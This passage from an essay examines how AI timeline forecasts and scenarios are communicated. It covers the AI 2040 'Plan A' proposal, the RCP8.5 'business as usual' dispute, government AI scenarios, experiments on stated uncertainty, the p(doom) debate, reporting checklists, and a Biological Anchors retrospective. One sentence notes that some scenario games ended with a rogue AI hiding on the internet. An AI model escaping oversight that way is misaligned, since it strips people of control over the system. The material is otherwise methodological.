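The group's next large scenario, published in July 2026, has a different purpose. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes the story as "a recommendation, not a prediction", and its full title includes "Plan A". In the story, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reported it as a proposal. According to Timewell, the group also sketches four other courses, ranging from a full-speed race to an indefinite halt.

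80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo from late July, puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it happens. Together these imply a 4% to 17% chance that the world follows something like the plan and avoids catastrophe. A low figure isn't a reason to reject the plan, which may still be the best one available, but quoting 2040 as the group's forecast for superintelligence would be a serious mistake. In the same interview, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

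It is harder to tell which parts of the story are recommendations. Kokotajlo's rule is that everything except the key recommendations is a prediction of what would follow from them, but he admits to grey areas. For example, the American government in the story shares the wealth from AI through a "citizens' dividend" that pays foreigners less than Americans. The authors recommend a dividend with some foreign aid, but the lower payment is their guess at what politicians would do, and they would prefer equal payments in the long run. A reader could easily quote the lower payment as their proposal. Kokotajlo said the authors had noticed the problem before the launch and written a supplement about it, but "could have been more clear". They could, for instance, have marked the recommendations in the story itself with a coloured line in the margin.

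The plan also depends on an assumed starting point. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably. The story can therefore help readers judge whether China might accept a deal that America offered, but not whether America would offer one.

The same limit applies to the group's role-playing exercises, in which people act as governments, companies and AIs. The group has run about 100, and in roughly 10 of them the players began with an informal agreement between the US and China to try something like Plan A. Those games went much better on average, which is some evidence that a deal would help, at least in the players' judgement, but no evidence that one is likely. About four of the 100 games ended with most data centres shut down, a secret government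 AI project still running and a rogue AI hiding on the internet, but that doesn't mean this outcome has a 4% chance, because the organisers chose where the games began.

Several critics attacked the premises. Semafor wrote that the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo himself told 80,000 Hours that a major deal with China, a real slowdown by companies and full openness about research all seem unlikely, and that openness is probably the least likely. For a plan, the important question is whether anyone could make these things happen. Kokotajlo now wishes the story had America regulate its own companies before approaching China, because he considers that order more plausible and more effective.

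A reader commenting below the announcement identifies assumptions that the authors may not have noticed making. The reader thinks the story assumes that American politicians will soon treat AI and competition with China as a single issue, and objects that the government never takes over the AI companies. Another commenter, on AI Futures Project's forum post, argues that limits on data centres will fail if researchers publish a learning algorithm that needs only modest hardware. A defender of the plan replies that it includes significant attempts to slow the improvement of algorithms, but the commenter objects that scientists could still share what they find. They disagree largely about whether superintelligence will need enormous computing power, a factual premise that the authors could list with a probability.

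*Superintelligence soon* (Pethokoukis, 2026) argues that one plainly absurd key premise is enough to dismiss a whole scenario, and its subtitle singles out the economics. That rule is too strong for a plan, because its parts can succeed or fail separately. Inspections of data centres could still make AI safer even without the scenario's annual doubling of the economy. But that growth is a prediction, not a recommendation, so it is fair to reject it as implausible. The plan also relies on it to pay for the citizens' dividend when only 8% of Americans have jobs.

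### RCP8.5

Climate researchers have argued for longer over a scenario's label. RCP8.5 (Representative Concentration Pathway 8.5) is one of several greenhouse gas pathways that researchers developed for the 2014 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought* puts the resulting warming at 5°C.

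According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), researchers developed RCP8.5 as a high-emissions scenario, but scientific and popular writers widely described it as "business as usual". The phrase can mean that governments adopt no climate policies, or that events go as expected. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, notes that the phrase suggests a likely outcome if society makes no concerted effort to cut emissions. Critics doubted that RCP8.5 was likely even without such an effort, because it assumes a dramatic expansion of coal use. Other energy sources could displace coal without any climate policy if they became cheaper.

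In *Emissions*, a January 2020 comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters asked people to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They argued that more realistic baselines make for better policy. E&E News' *Worst climate scenario probably won’t happen, scientists say* reports their concern that an unreasonable scenario can make the goals of the Paris Agreement look harder to reach than they are.

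The climate scientist Michael Mann replied the same day in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading* (Mann, 2020). He connected the comment to an earlier article in which Hausfather had argued that business as usual would probably bring only about 3°C of warming. The range usually cited from past IPCC projections was 3°C to 5°C. The dispute over warming is partly separate from the one over emissions, because warming also depends on how strongly the climate responds. Someone can agree that RCP8.5 is an unlikely path for emissions and still think that 3°C is too low.

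In *BAU wow wow* (2020), another climate scientist, Gavin Schmidt, wrote that he was fine with dropping the term "business as usual", and that the last IPCC report had already suggested doing so, but that the change was "just not very substantive". He is right that a new name doesn't change any calculations, but it does change what readers conclude from them. A study of crop losses under RCP8.5 estimates what would happen if emissions were very high. When the scenario is called "business as usual", readers take the estimate as a forecast of what will happen unless governments act.

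Defenders of RCP8.5 also pointed out that it had closely tracked the world's total carbon dioxide emissions so far. But when researchers made the same comparison with a newer set of pathways, two with lower emissions matched the near-term totals much better than the successor to RCP8.5 did. As with the curves for AI's time horizon, a good match over a few years can't establish which pathway emissions will follow through the end of the century.

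A high-emissions pathway is still useful. An engineer designing a sea wall needs to know how bad things could get, and "high-emissions case" is a good label for that purpose.

### Official AI scenarios

Governments mostly use AI scenarios as stress tests and tend not to assign them probabilities. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They call all four plausible but "not predictions". They assign no probabilities because they consider the future of AI too uncertain, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of progress.

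*AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the British Government Office for Science in June 2026, describes five scenarios and treats estimates of their likelihood as "outside the scope". The scenarios also assume no policy intervention by the British government, so that departments can test policies against them. This is a sensible baseline for a stress test, but it has the same weakness as "business as usual". Anyone who quotes the "Take-Off" scenario as a forecast is also forecasting that the government will not intervene on AI before 2030.

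When scenarios come without probabilities, readers may wrongly treat them as equally likely. For its original 2023 set, the British office picked five major uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Removing the implausible and incoherent ones left 13, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. The 2026 set follows the same method with six uncertainties. One scenario in five has AI taking off because the experts wanted contrast, so that proportion is not evidence that the chance is 20%.

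Such a report can also contain forecasts, which the label "not predictions" doesn't cover. The British office's key findings include that AI capabilities will continue to increase and that a few companies will probably continue to dominate the most advanced AI. Readers can hold the office to both. In the OECD's stalling scenario, AI stays at roughly its level of October 2025, when the paper's evidence ends. This has already proved wrong, because AI has since moved well beyond that level. AI could still plateau, but only at a higher level.

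Leaving out probabilities is defensible when the purpose is to find weaknesses. It is useful for a department to learn that its plans would fail if AI took over most office work, however likely that is. But the department needs probabilities to decide how much to spend on precautions. Suppose a precaution costs £1 billion and would save £10 billion, but only in the Take-Off scenario. It is worth buying if that scenario has more than a 10% chance. Officials who read "plausible" as 2% and officials who read it as 30% would make opposite decisions. The OECD and the British office could leave probabilities out of their scenarios and publish the range of their experts' estimates in an annex. Even a range as wide as the 5% to 20% for Plan A would show officials how much the experts disagree.

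## How readers respond to stated uncertainty

Publishing a range helps only if readers notice it, and forecasters may fear that readers who do notice will trust them less. Psychologists have tested both effects, mostly with statistics about unemployment, disease and climate. As of 2026, no published experiment seems to have compared readers' reactions to an AI forecast with and without stated uncertainty, so the findings below may not fully apply to AI forecasts.

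### Ranges and verbal hedges

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw no range but read that the estimate was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

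On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 when no uncertainty was stated, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The drop for the range was small enough to be due to chance. The table pools all four experiments and gives each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary. One standard deviation was roughly 1.35 points of trust in the first experiment, so an effect of −0.15 is a drop of about a fifth of a point.

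| Compared with the number alone | Range added | Sentence added |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Readers should trust an uncertain figure somewhat less, but the sentence seems to have made them too doubtful. The unemployment range extended only 5% either side of the estimate, and readers who weren't told this assumed the uncertainty was greater.

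Small differences in wording affected trust in the third experiment, which was about a fall in unemployment of 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" didn't significantly reduce trust in the number. Giving the range without the 116,000, or writing "±99,000", reduced trust by about half a point, though the ± format didn't clearly reduce it in a later experiment on migration. The word "estimated" had no effect, even on how uncertain the number seemed. Writing "an estimated 2029" in a forecast therefore probably doesn't tell readers that the date is uncertain.

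The top of that unemployment range is 13 times the bottom, about the same ratio as in METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Readers tolerated the range, which is encouraging, but they may not take in how wide a range is. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the width made no clear difference to how uncertain readers thought the number was. A forecaster with a range of 2027 to 2050 should probably also say in words that it is very wide.

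The fifth experiment ran on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" found the figure slightly more uncertain than those who saw 3.9% alone, by 0.19 standard deviations. They trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much.

### Replications and projections

Several of the same researchers repeated the test during the pandemic (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*). They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a sentence about uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the sentence reduced trust in the source. The effects followed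 the same pattern as in the earlier test but were smaller.

Their second study, which is closer to forecasting, gave 2,309 British adults either an estimate of current daily deaths or a projection for the coming week (591 a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081). Across both versions, people who saw a range trusted the number as much as those who didn't. But the range didn't make the projection seem more uncertain (3.94 out of seven with it, 3.99 without). Trust may have held up because readers learned little from the range. They already considered the projection more uncertain than the current figure, so perhaps they expect any forecast to be uncertain.

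Other studies suggest that ranges can reduce trust. Kerr and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (2025) reports two randomised trials that tested summaries of research on whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. In Norway, adding a margin of error to a plain-language summary made the information seem less trustworthy. In the United States, the drop was much smaller and could have been due to chance. Ranges usually reduce trust only slightly, but forecasters can't assume they will have no effect.

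Most of these studies measured trust right after people read a text, but AI forecasters revise their dates every few months and need readers to trust them afterwards. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment by Batteux and colleagues that tracked trust through a revision. Participants heard a government representative describe how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, then learned that it worked less well than stated. Trust generally fell, but less among those whose first message had admitted uncertainty. If the same holds for AI, a forecaster who states a wide range in April will lose less credibility by moving the median in December.

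### Probability words

Many forecasters use words such as "likely" instead of numbers. The IPCC defines each of its probability words as a numerical range and prints the definitions in its reports. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the words as defined, using 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community.

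The volunteers read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each, they gave their best estimate of the probability its authors meant, and the lowest and highest probabilities that seemed consistent with the sentence. One group of 65 had no definitions, and another of 67 could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The table below shows how many people gave a range that fell entirely within the official one.

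| Term | Official meaning | Without definitions | With definitions available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 3% | 6% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 8% | 16% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 9% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 5% | 8% |

This test is strict because a range fails if either end falls outside the official one. But about half of each group gave "very unlikely" a range that lay entirely above 10%. Readers interpreted the terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the official ones, so they took strong statements for weak ones. A glossary at the front of a report or in an appendix evidently does little to prevent this.

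Readers understand probability words better when the figures are printed next to them each time. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later study with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Readers who saw "very likely (greater than 90%)" came closer to the intended meaning and distinguished the terms more clearly than readers who only had the translation table. The improvement appeared in every sample. Still, only 40% of people shown the figures gave percentages that matched the definitions, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma. Budescu suggested to them that some people can't fully set aside their own views about the climate. Readers of AI forecasts would probably have the same difficulty with their views about AI.

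Defining probability terms to match ordinary use also helps. When Budescu's team set the boundaries between terms to fit how Americans use them, about 40% of British and Australian readers' interpretations fell within those boundaries, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. The IPCC reserves "very likely" for probabilities of at least 90%, but in ordinary use the term covers a much wider range.

*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025) suggests that negative terms such as "unlikely" can also make readers doubt the evidence for a statement and the agreement among scientists. A forecaster who means a 10% chance can avoid these problems by writing "a 10% chance".

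### Detailed stories

A vivid story can also distort readers' sense of probability. People often judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone, which can't be true. The standard evidence is *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* by Tversky and Kahneman (1983). Their best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Of 142 students, 85% said she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

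In a more relevant test in 1982, they asked 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. Adding a cause roughly tripled the average estimate (a geometric mean), from 0.14% for the suspension alone to 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

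Each analyst saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. Readers of a scenario such as AI 2027 likewise see the detailed story without a plain version to compare it with. It is unknown whether such scenarios inflate readers' estimates, because nobody seems to have compared the estimates of people who read each version.

Researchers have reproduced the Linda result many times but disagree about its cause. Some participants may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, in which case they aren't making a mistake. The wording of the question also matters a lot. In a medical version of the problem, Tversky and Kahneman found the error in 65% of people who estimated percentages, but only 25% of those who estimated how many people out of 100 fitted each description. Scenario authors could likewise write that AI takes over AI research by 2030 in, say, 40 of 100 possible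 futures, and that the story describes one of the 40.

### The dispute over extinction probabilities

Some critics think certain forecasts would mislead less without numbers. They object mainly to *p(doom)*, a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. These figures reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that researchers may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it as it would if Boeing's head of safety gave a one-in-ten chance of disaster. This is a journalist's impression that no experiment has tested.

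Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that people trust these probabilities more because they resemble better-founded ones. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining records of small impacts with physics. Forecasters have neither similar past cases nor a reliable theory for extinction caused by AI, so they have to guess.

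In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but their guesses about the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 still varied widely. The median AI expert gave 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past accuracy can't show which forecaster to believe. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold, yet telling the two apart by their scores would take about 100 million forecasts under a common scoring rule. The number is that high largely because it assumes the two forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would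 be enough, still far more than any person could answer.

When they republished the essay in 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that they consider numerical forecasts good in general and don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead. Narayanan advises a panel of AI experts that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. They don't expect AI safety advocates to stop quoting probabilities, but they want policymakers to understand that these particular numbers don't come from a validated method.

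They also exempt forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores and economic effects. These events happen often enough for forecasters to build a track record, and preparing for economic disruption needs less justification than restricting AI development. The exemption clearly covers METR's time horizons, but whether it covers forecasts of when AI will take over AI research is less clear, because that has never happened and people use those forecasts to argue for restrictions.

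Hickman (2024) replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that people who avoid numbers are still making estimates. A word such as "negligible" implies an estimate, but readers can't tell what it is. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. This is a forecast about a risk they say nobody can estimate, and it is harder to challenge without a number.

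Numbers also let people spot contradictions between beliefs that a phrase like "very unlikely" would hide. One of Hickman's examples shows this unintentionally. An imaginary sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, so the original extinction estimate should have been at least ten times as high.

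Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, also defends numbers because they let people track changes and hold forecasters to account. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion, while newspapers were printing confident claims that it wouldn't happen. That question had an answer within three months, but even a precise forecast of extinction can't be scored, because nobody would be left to score it. Forecasters can be scored on their predictions of earlier warning signs, though skill at predicting those may not carry over to the final catastrophe.

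Stating a probability as a number doesn't guarantee that readers will understand it. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. Part of the problem is that the term "p(doom)" is ambiguous. A commenter under *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* complains that it can mean an AI takeover, human extinction or the loss of everything valuable in the future, which may have very different probabilities.

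Hickman is more convincing on whether to publish a number, while Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing on how readers are likely to interpret it. A forecaster can satisfy both by naming the event and the date, giving the main reason, and saying that the figure is a personal judgement rather than a model output. "I'd guess 10%, mostly because we can't yet control systems smarter than us" is much harder to mistake for an actuary's estimate than "p(doom): 10%".

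### Which practices have evidence behind them

| Practice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Put a range beside the central number | Tested repeatedly. It usually costs little trust, but readers may overlook it in a projection |
| Print figures beside every probability word | Tested in 25 samples. It improves understanding, though many people still misread the words |
| Admit uncertainty before a revision is needed | Tested with vaccine claims. It reduced the later loss of trust |
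| Give the probability of the broad claim beside a scenario | Reasonable, given the conjunction experiments, but untested on scenarios |
| Put the condition in the headline | Reasonable but untested |
| List the conclusions a study doesn't support, as METR did | Reasonable but untested |
| Label a number as a personal judgement | Reasonable but untested |

The argument for putting conditions in headlines is based on how forecasts spread, as with the misreported AI 2027 dates. A longer headline might deter or confuse some readers, and only a test would show how often.

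Researchers could test this cheaply by randomly assigning people to see either Gould and Bostock's title about a 126-day delay or the clearer wording, then asking how sure they are of the delay and how much they trust the forecasters. With about 700 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, the size van der Bles and colleagues found for the effect of ranges on trust in a number.

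## Checklists, open code and scoring afterwards

Readers can understand a clearly worded forecast and still not know whether it is any good. They can learn more by checking the report for missing information, rerunning the model, and later comparing the forecast with what happened. Health researchers and ecologists have more experience with such checks than AI forecasters do, and have measured how often authors cooperate.

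### Three checklists

*Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) introduced EPIFORGE 2020, a checklist for reporting epidemic forecasts. Its organisers invited 69 specialists to help choose the items, and 46 took part. The panel rated the importance of each proposed item from 1 to 10, kept those that averaged at least 8, and discussed those with middling scores at a final meeting.

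GATHER covers estimates of past and present health, such as a country's child mortality. A working group convened by the World Health Organization published it as *Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting* (Stevens, Alkema and colleagues, 2016). Like AI forecasters, the researchers who make these estimates use a statistical model to combine patchy data from many sources.

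The ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details) is a standard format for describing simulations. Ecologists developed it for simulations of many individuals, such as fish in a stream. In *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*, Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020) argue that the format would suit any simulation.

| Topic | EPIFORGE (19 items) | GATHER (18 items) | ODD (7 elements) |
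|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Call the work a forecast or prediction in the title or abstract; define what it forecasts | Define the quantity, population and period; name the funders | State a specific purpose and the real-world patterns used to judge the model |
| Data | Give sources and processing steps; share the data or explain why not | Also say how the data were found, what was left out and which data may be biased | Give the starting values and input data |
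| Method | Describe the model and its assumptions; share the code or explain why not | Give an overview, every step with formulas, how the final model was chosen, and where to get the code | List the model's entities and variables, the order of events, the design ideas and the details of each part |
| Testing | Say whether the forecast was made in advance; explain the tests and accuracy measure; compare with a simpler model | Report any tests of performance and sensitivity | No separate element |
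| Uncertainty | Justify how far ahead the forecast looks; explain the uncertainty | Give a range and say which sources of uncertainty it covers and omits | No separate element |
| Results | Add a plain-language summary, a dated version, weaknesses, policy implications and how far the results apply elsewhere | Share the results as data; explain changes since the last estimates; discuss limits | No separate element |

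ODD leaves testing and results to the rest of the paper. The supplement *Describing simulation experiments* (Grimm, 2020) recommends a separate section for calibration, experiments and analysis of the model. An AI forecaster could disclose tuned parameters there.

ODD's most useful advice for AI forecasters is to "describe what the program does, not what you think the model does". Grimm and colleagues found that modellers tend to describe the model in their heads, which is simpler than the one in the code. The AI 2027 write-up, for example, presented a curve fit that the simulation never used. ODD also rejects vague purposes such as "to explore" a system, because readers can't judge whether a model has achieved them.

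None of the three has an item for forecasters to report their own belief separately from the model output, and neither does Costa's six-item report for AI forecasts. A checklist for AI forecasting needs this item because the belief and the output often differ by years.

### Whether authors comply

Before GATHER existed, authors left out much of the information it lists. Cokljat, Henderson and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting of health estimates prior to GATHER*, checked 212 articles and United Nations reports published from 2010 to 2015. On average, these publications met 47% of the items, with individual scores from 6% to 85%.

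| Information | Share of studies that gave it |
|---|---|
| Overview of the method | 93% |
| Discussion of limitations | 83% |
| A range or other measure of uncertainty | 73% |
| Detailed method, with formulas | 38% |
| How the authors chose the final model | 23% |
| Which sources of uncertainty the range covers and omits | 19% |
| Input data in a usable file | 6% |
| How to get the code | 3% |

Most authors gave an overview and a range, but few gave enough detail to check either. Likewise, a long methods section in an AI forecast doesn't mean the important details are there.

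A published checklist may go unused. Chaturvedi, Bartz and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines on reporting and assessing dynamic mathematical models of infectious diseases*, found 53 sets of guidance for reporting or assessing models. In a random sample of 100 recent infectious disease modelling studies, they found only one that reported following a guideline. Other modellers may have followed one without saying so.

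Some authors adopt a checklist only in name. *On code sharing and model documentation of published individual and agent-based models* (Janssen, Pritchard and Lee, 2020) found that 9.5% of the 7,500 papers in a database on simulations of individuals used the ODD protocol, but many of those did not describe the model in detail. Papers that used ODD included source code more often (33%, against 9% of the rest). But careful authors may be more likely to do both, so ODD may not be the cause.

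Pressure from journals seems to help. According to *Reporting guidelines in global health research* (Marušić and Campbell, 2016), reports of randomised trials became more complete when medical journals endorsed the CONSORT checklist. In Janssen and colleagues' database, code was available for 46% of papers in a journal that recommends sharing it, compared with 11% of papers overall. Most AI forecasts appear on blogs and forums, which have no editor to require a reporting form. Funders could require one instead, although code was available for only 14% of the papers supported by the US National Science Foundation.

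This evidence is about complete reporting. It doesn't show that checklists make forecasts more accurate, though Stevens and colleagues suggest that filling one in may help analysts notice their own mistakes.

### A completed form

The form below takes the items that carry over and applies them to the date calculation from the opening section, in which a 16-hour time horizon doubles every 4 months until it reaches 2,000 hours. It adds a row for the overall judgement. All the entries are invented, including the test on past data.

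| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Forecast made in advance, on the condition that the doubling time stays constant |
| Target | First date when a public AI model has a 50% time horizon of 2,000 hours on version 1 of the test suite |
| Version | 1.0, 1 December 2026; no earlier versions |
| Funding and interests | No outside funding; no shares in AI companies |
| Data | Current horizon of 16 hours (fitted estimate, range 8 to 32) and the horizons of 12 earlier models |
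| Exclusions | Two models tested with different agent software |
| Equation | Wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current horizon) |
| Assumptions | The doubling time stays at 4 months; 2,000 hours, about a working year, is a useful threshold |
| Alternatives tried | Doubling time of 7 months: 49 months. Threshold of 6,000 hours: 34 months |
| Test on past data | Using data up to a year ago, the method predicted 11 hours for today; the actual figure is 16 |
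| Model output | 28 months (April 2029) |
| Range | 21 to 49 months, for doubling times of 3 to 7 months; omits errors in the current horizon and changes in the trend |
| Overall judgement | 36 months (December 2029), because long tasks may need skills that the suite doesn't test |
| Main weakness | The suite has few tasks longer than 16 hours |
| Code and data | One spreadsheet, in a permanent archive |
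| Scoring | On 1 December 2027, compare the best horizon with 128 hours (model output), 81 hours (overall judgement) and 52 hours (7-month doubling time); the fewest doublings away wins |
| Void if | The suite can't measure horizons of 128 hours by then |

The target row shows that the original calculation left open which models count, what success rate they need, and which version of the test applies. Two people who accepted "28 months" could later have disagreed about whether the forecast had come true.

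With the scoring row, readers can first check the forecast after one year instead of 28 months. At the model's 4 months per doubling, the horizon doubles three times in a year, from 16 hours to 128. The forecaster's overall judgement of 36 months implies a doubling time of about 5.1 months, which gives a horizon of about 81 hours after a year if the slower growth is spread evenly. A result of 75 hours would favour the forecaster's judgement over the model, although a single comparison couldn't settle which is better.

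Most of the form takes minutes to fill in for a model this small. The test on past data takes longer, but it is the row most likely to change the forecaster's mind. Here it shows that the same method would have underestimated the pace of progress a year ago, which is a reason to doubt the later date in the overall judgement.

### What a reader needs to rerun a model

To repeat a larger calculation, a reader needs:

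- the exact version of the code that produced the published result;
- the input data and every parameter value or distribution;
- the versions of any other software the code relies on;
- the seed, a number that makes the computer repeat the same random draws;
- instructions, and an output to compare with.

A link to the code-sharing website GitHub often isn't enough. Janssen and colleagues point out that the link may not show which version produced the results, and that the owner can delete the code at any time. They recommend a permanent archive that gives each version its own identifier. Even archived code can stop running or give different results after other software is updated.

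*When we can trust computers (and when we can't)* describes an attempt to obtain and build the code behind 402 papers. The researchers succeeded within half an hour for a third of the papers, and for just under half with significant extra effort. This was a lenient test, because a program can build without reproducing the published results.

Interactive web pages help readers explore a model, and both Davidson's takeoff model and the AI Futures Model have one. But readers can change only what the designer made adjustable. For example, a critic found the hidden link between hard and easy tasks in Davidson's model only by reading the code.

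Web pages also change. After AI Futures Project switched its default parameters from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's, a visitor who kept the defaults would have seen a different date. Cokljat and colleagues found a similar problem with United Nations databases, where new estimates often replace old ones and the figures people used at the time become hard to retrieve. Pollett and colleagues suggest giving web-based forecasting tools dated versions too.

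Rerunning the code shows that it produces the published dates, but it also reproduces any bugs. A stronger check is to write a new program from the published description. If their results differ, either the description is incomplete or one of the programs has a mistake. ronbodkin's rebuilt version of the AI Futures Model came within a month of the original median, which is good evidence against a large coding error in the parts he rebuilt, but not evidence that the equations are right.

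### Outside review

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, that influential AI models lack independent validation. They want outsiders to challenge the models' core assumptions, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes as they arrive. They add that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and that reviewers should come from universities, governments and civil society.

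Volunteers such as titotal have done much of this work so far. They review the models that interest them, so an important model may get no review. Regular funding would help, but a funder with strong views on AI could influence which models reviewers criticize.

Review can be quick. During the COVID-19 pandemic, British modellers advised the government through a group called SPI-M. *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* describes how other members quickly reviewed the data and methods behind new results. AI forecasters who publish within days of an event, as Lifland and colleagues did in November, could ask a rival group to review their data and methods in the same way.

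AI models wrote most of the RAND review's text under human direction. Sarma and colleagues doubt that anyone could repeat the process exactly, because newer models have replaced the ones they used. Forecasters who use AI to estimate their inputs will face the same problem. They should archive the AI's answers as well as the prompts, so that others can at least check the calculations based on those answers.

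### Rules for scoring

A forecaster who revises a predicted date every quarter will eventually have one version that looks good. To keep people from remembering only that one, someone has to save every version with its publication date and decide, before the outcome is known, which versions to score and how.

For probabilities, a common rule is the *Brier score*, the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The rule rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, but 0.30 by saying 100%.

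A score shows how far off a forecast was, but not why. To find the cause, the scorer also needs the inputs and the steps that led from them to the forecast.

### Biological Anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a long report on when AI would match human abilities. People usually call it Biological Anchors. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, calls it the landmark AI forecast of the early 2020s. In outline, it worked like this:

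1. Start from the computation used to train the best AI of the time. GPT-3 had taken about 10²³ operations.
2. Estimate how much computation would be enough to train human-level AI. Cotra used several comparisons with biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, and took a weighted average.
3. Project how much companies would spend on training and how quickly computation would get cheaper.
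4. Project algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same results with less computation.
5. Find the date when the available computation, adjusted for better algorithms, reaches the requirement.

The median in Cotra's model was 2053. By 2026, most forecasts that Astral Codex Ten considers plausible ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Its retrospective draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the inputs of Davidson's later model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Most of Crox's criticisms also apply to Cotra's model.

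| Input | How it has held up |
|---|---|
| Growth in spending | Close |
| Fall in the price of computation | Close |
| Longer training runs | Left out |
| Algorithmic progress | Far too low: about 1.3-fold a year, against 3-fold in Epoch AI's data |
| Computation needed for human-level AI | Unknown until someone builds it |

Cotra had anticipated the weak point, writing that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. Her main source was a study of image recognition. In 2019, the best program needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, a program from 2012, to reach the same performance, which meant the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

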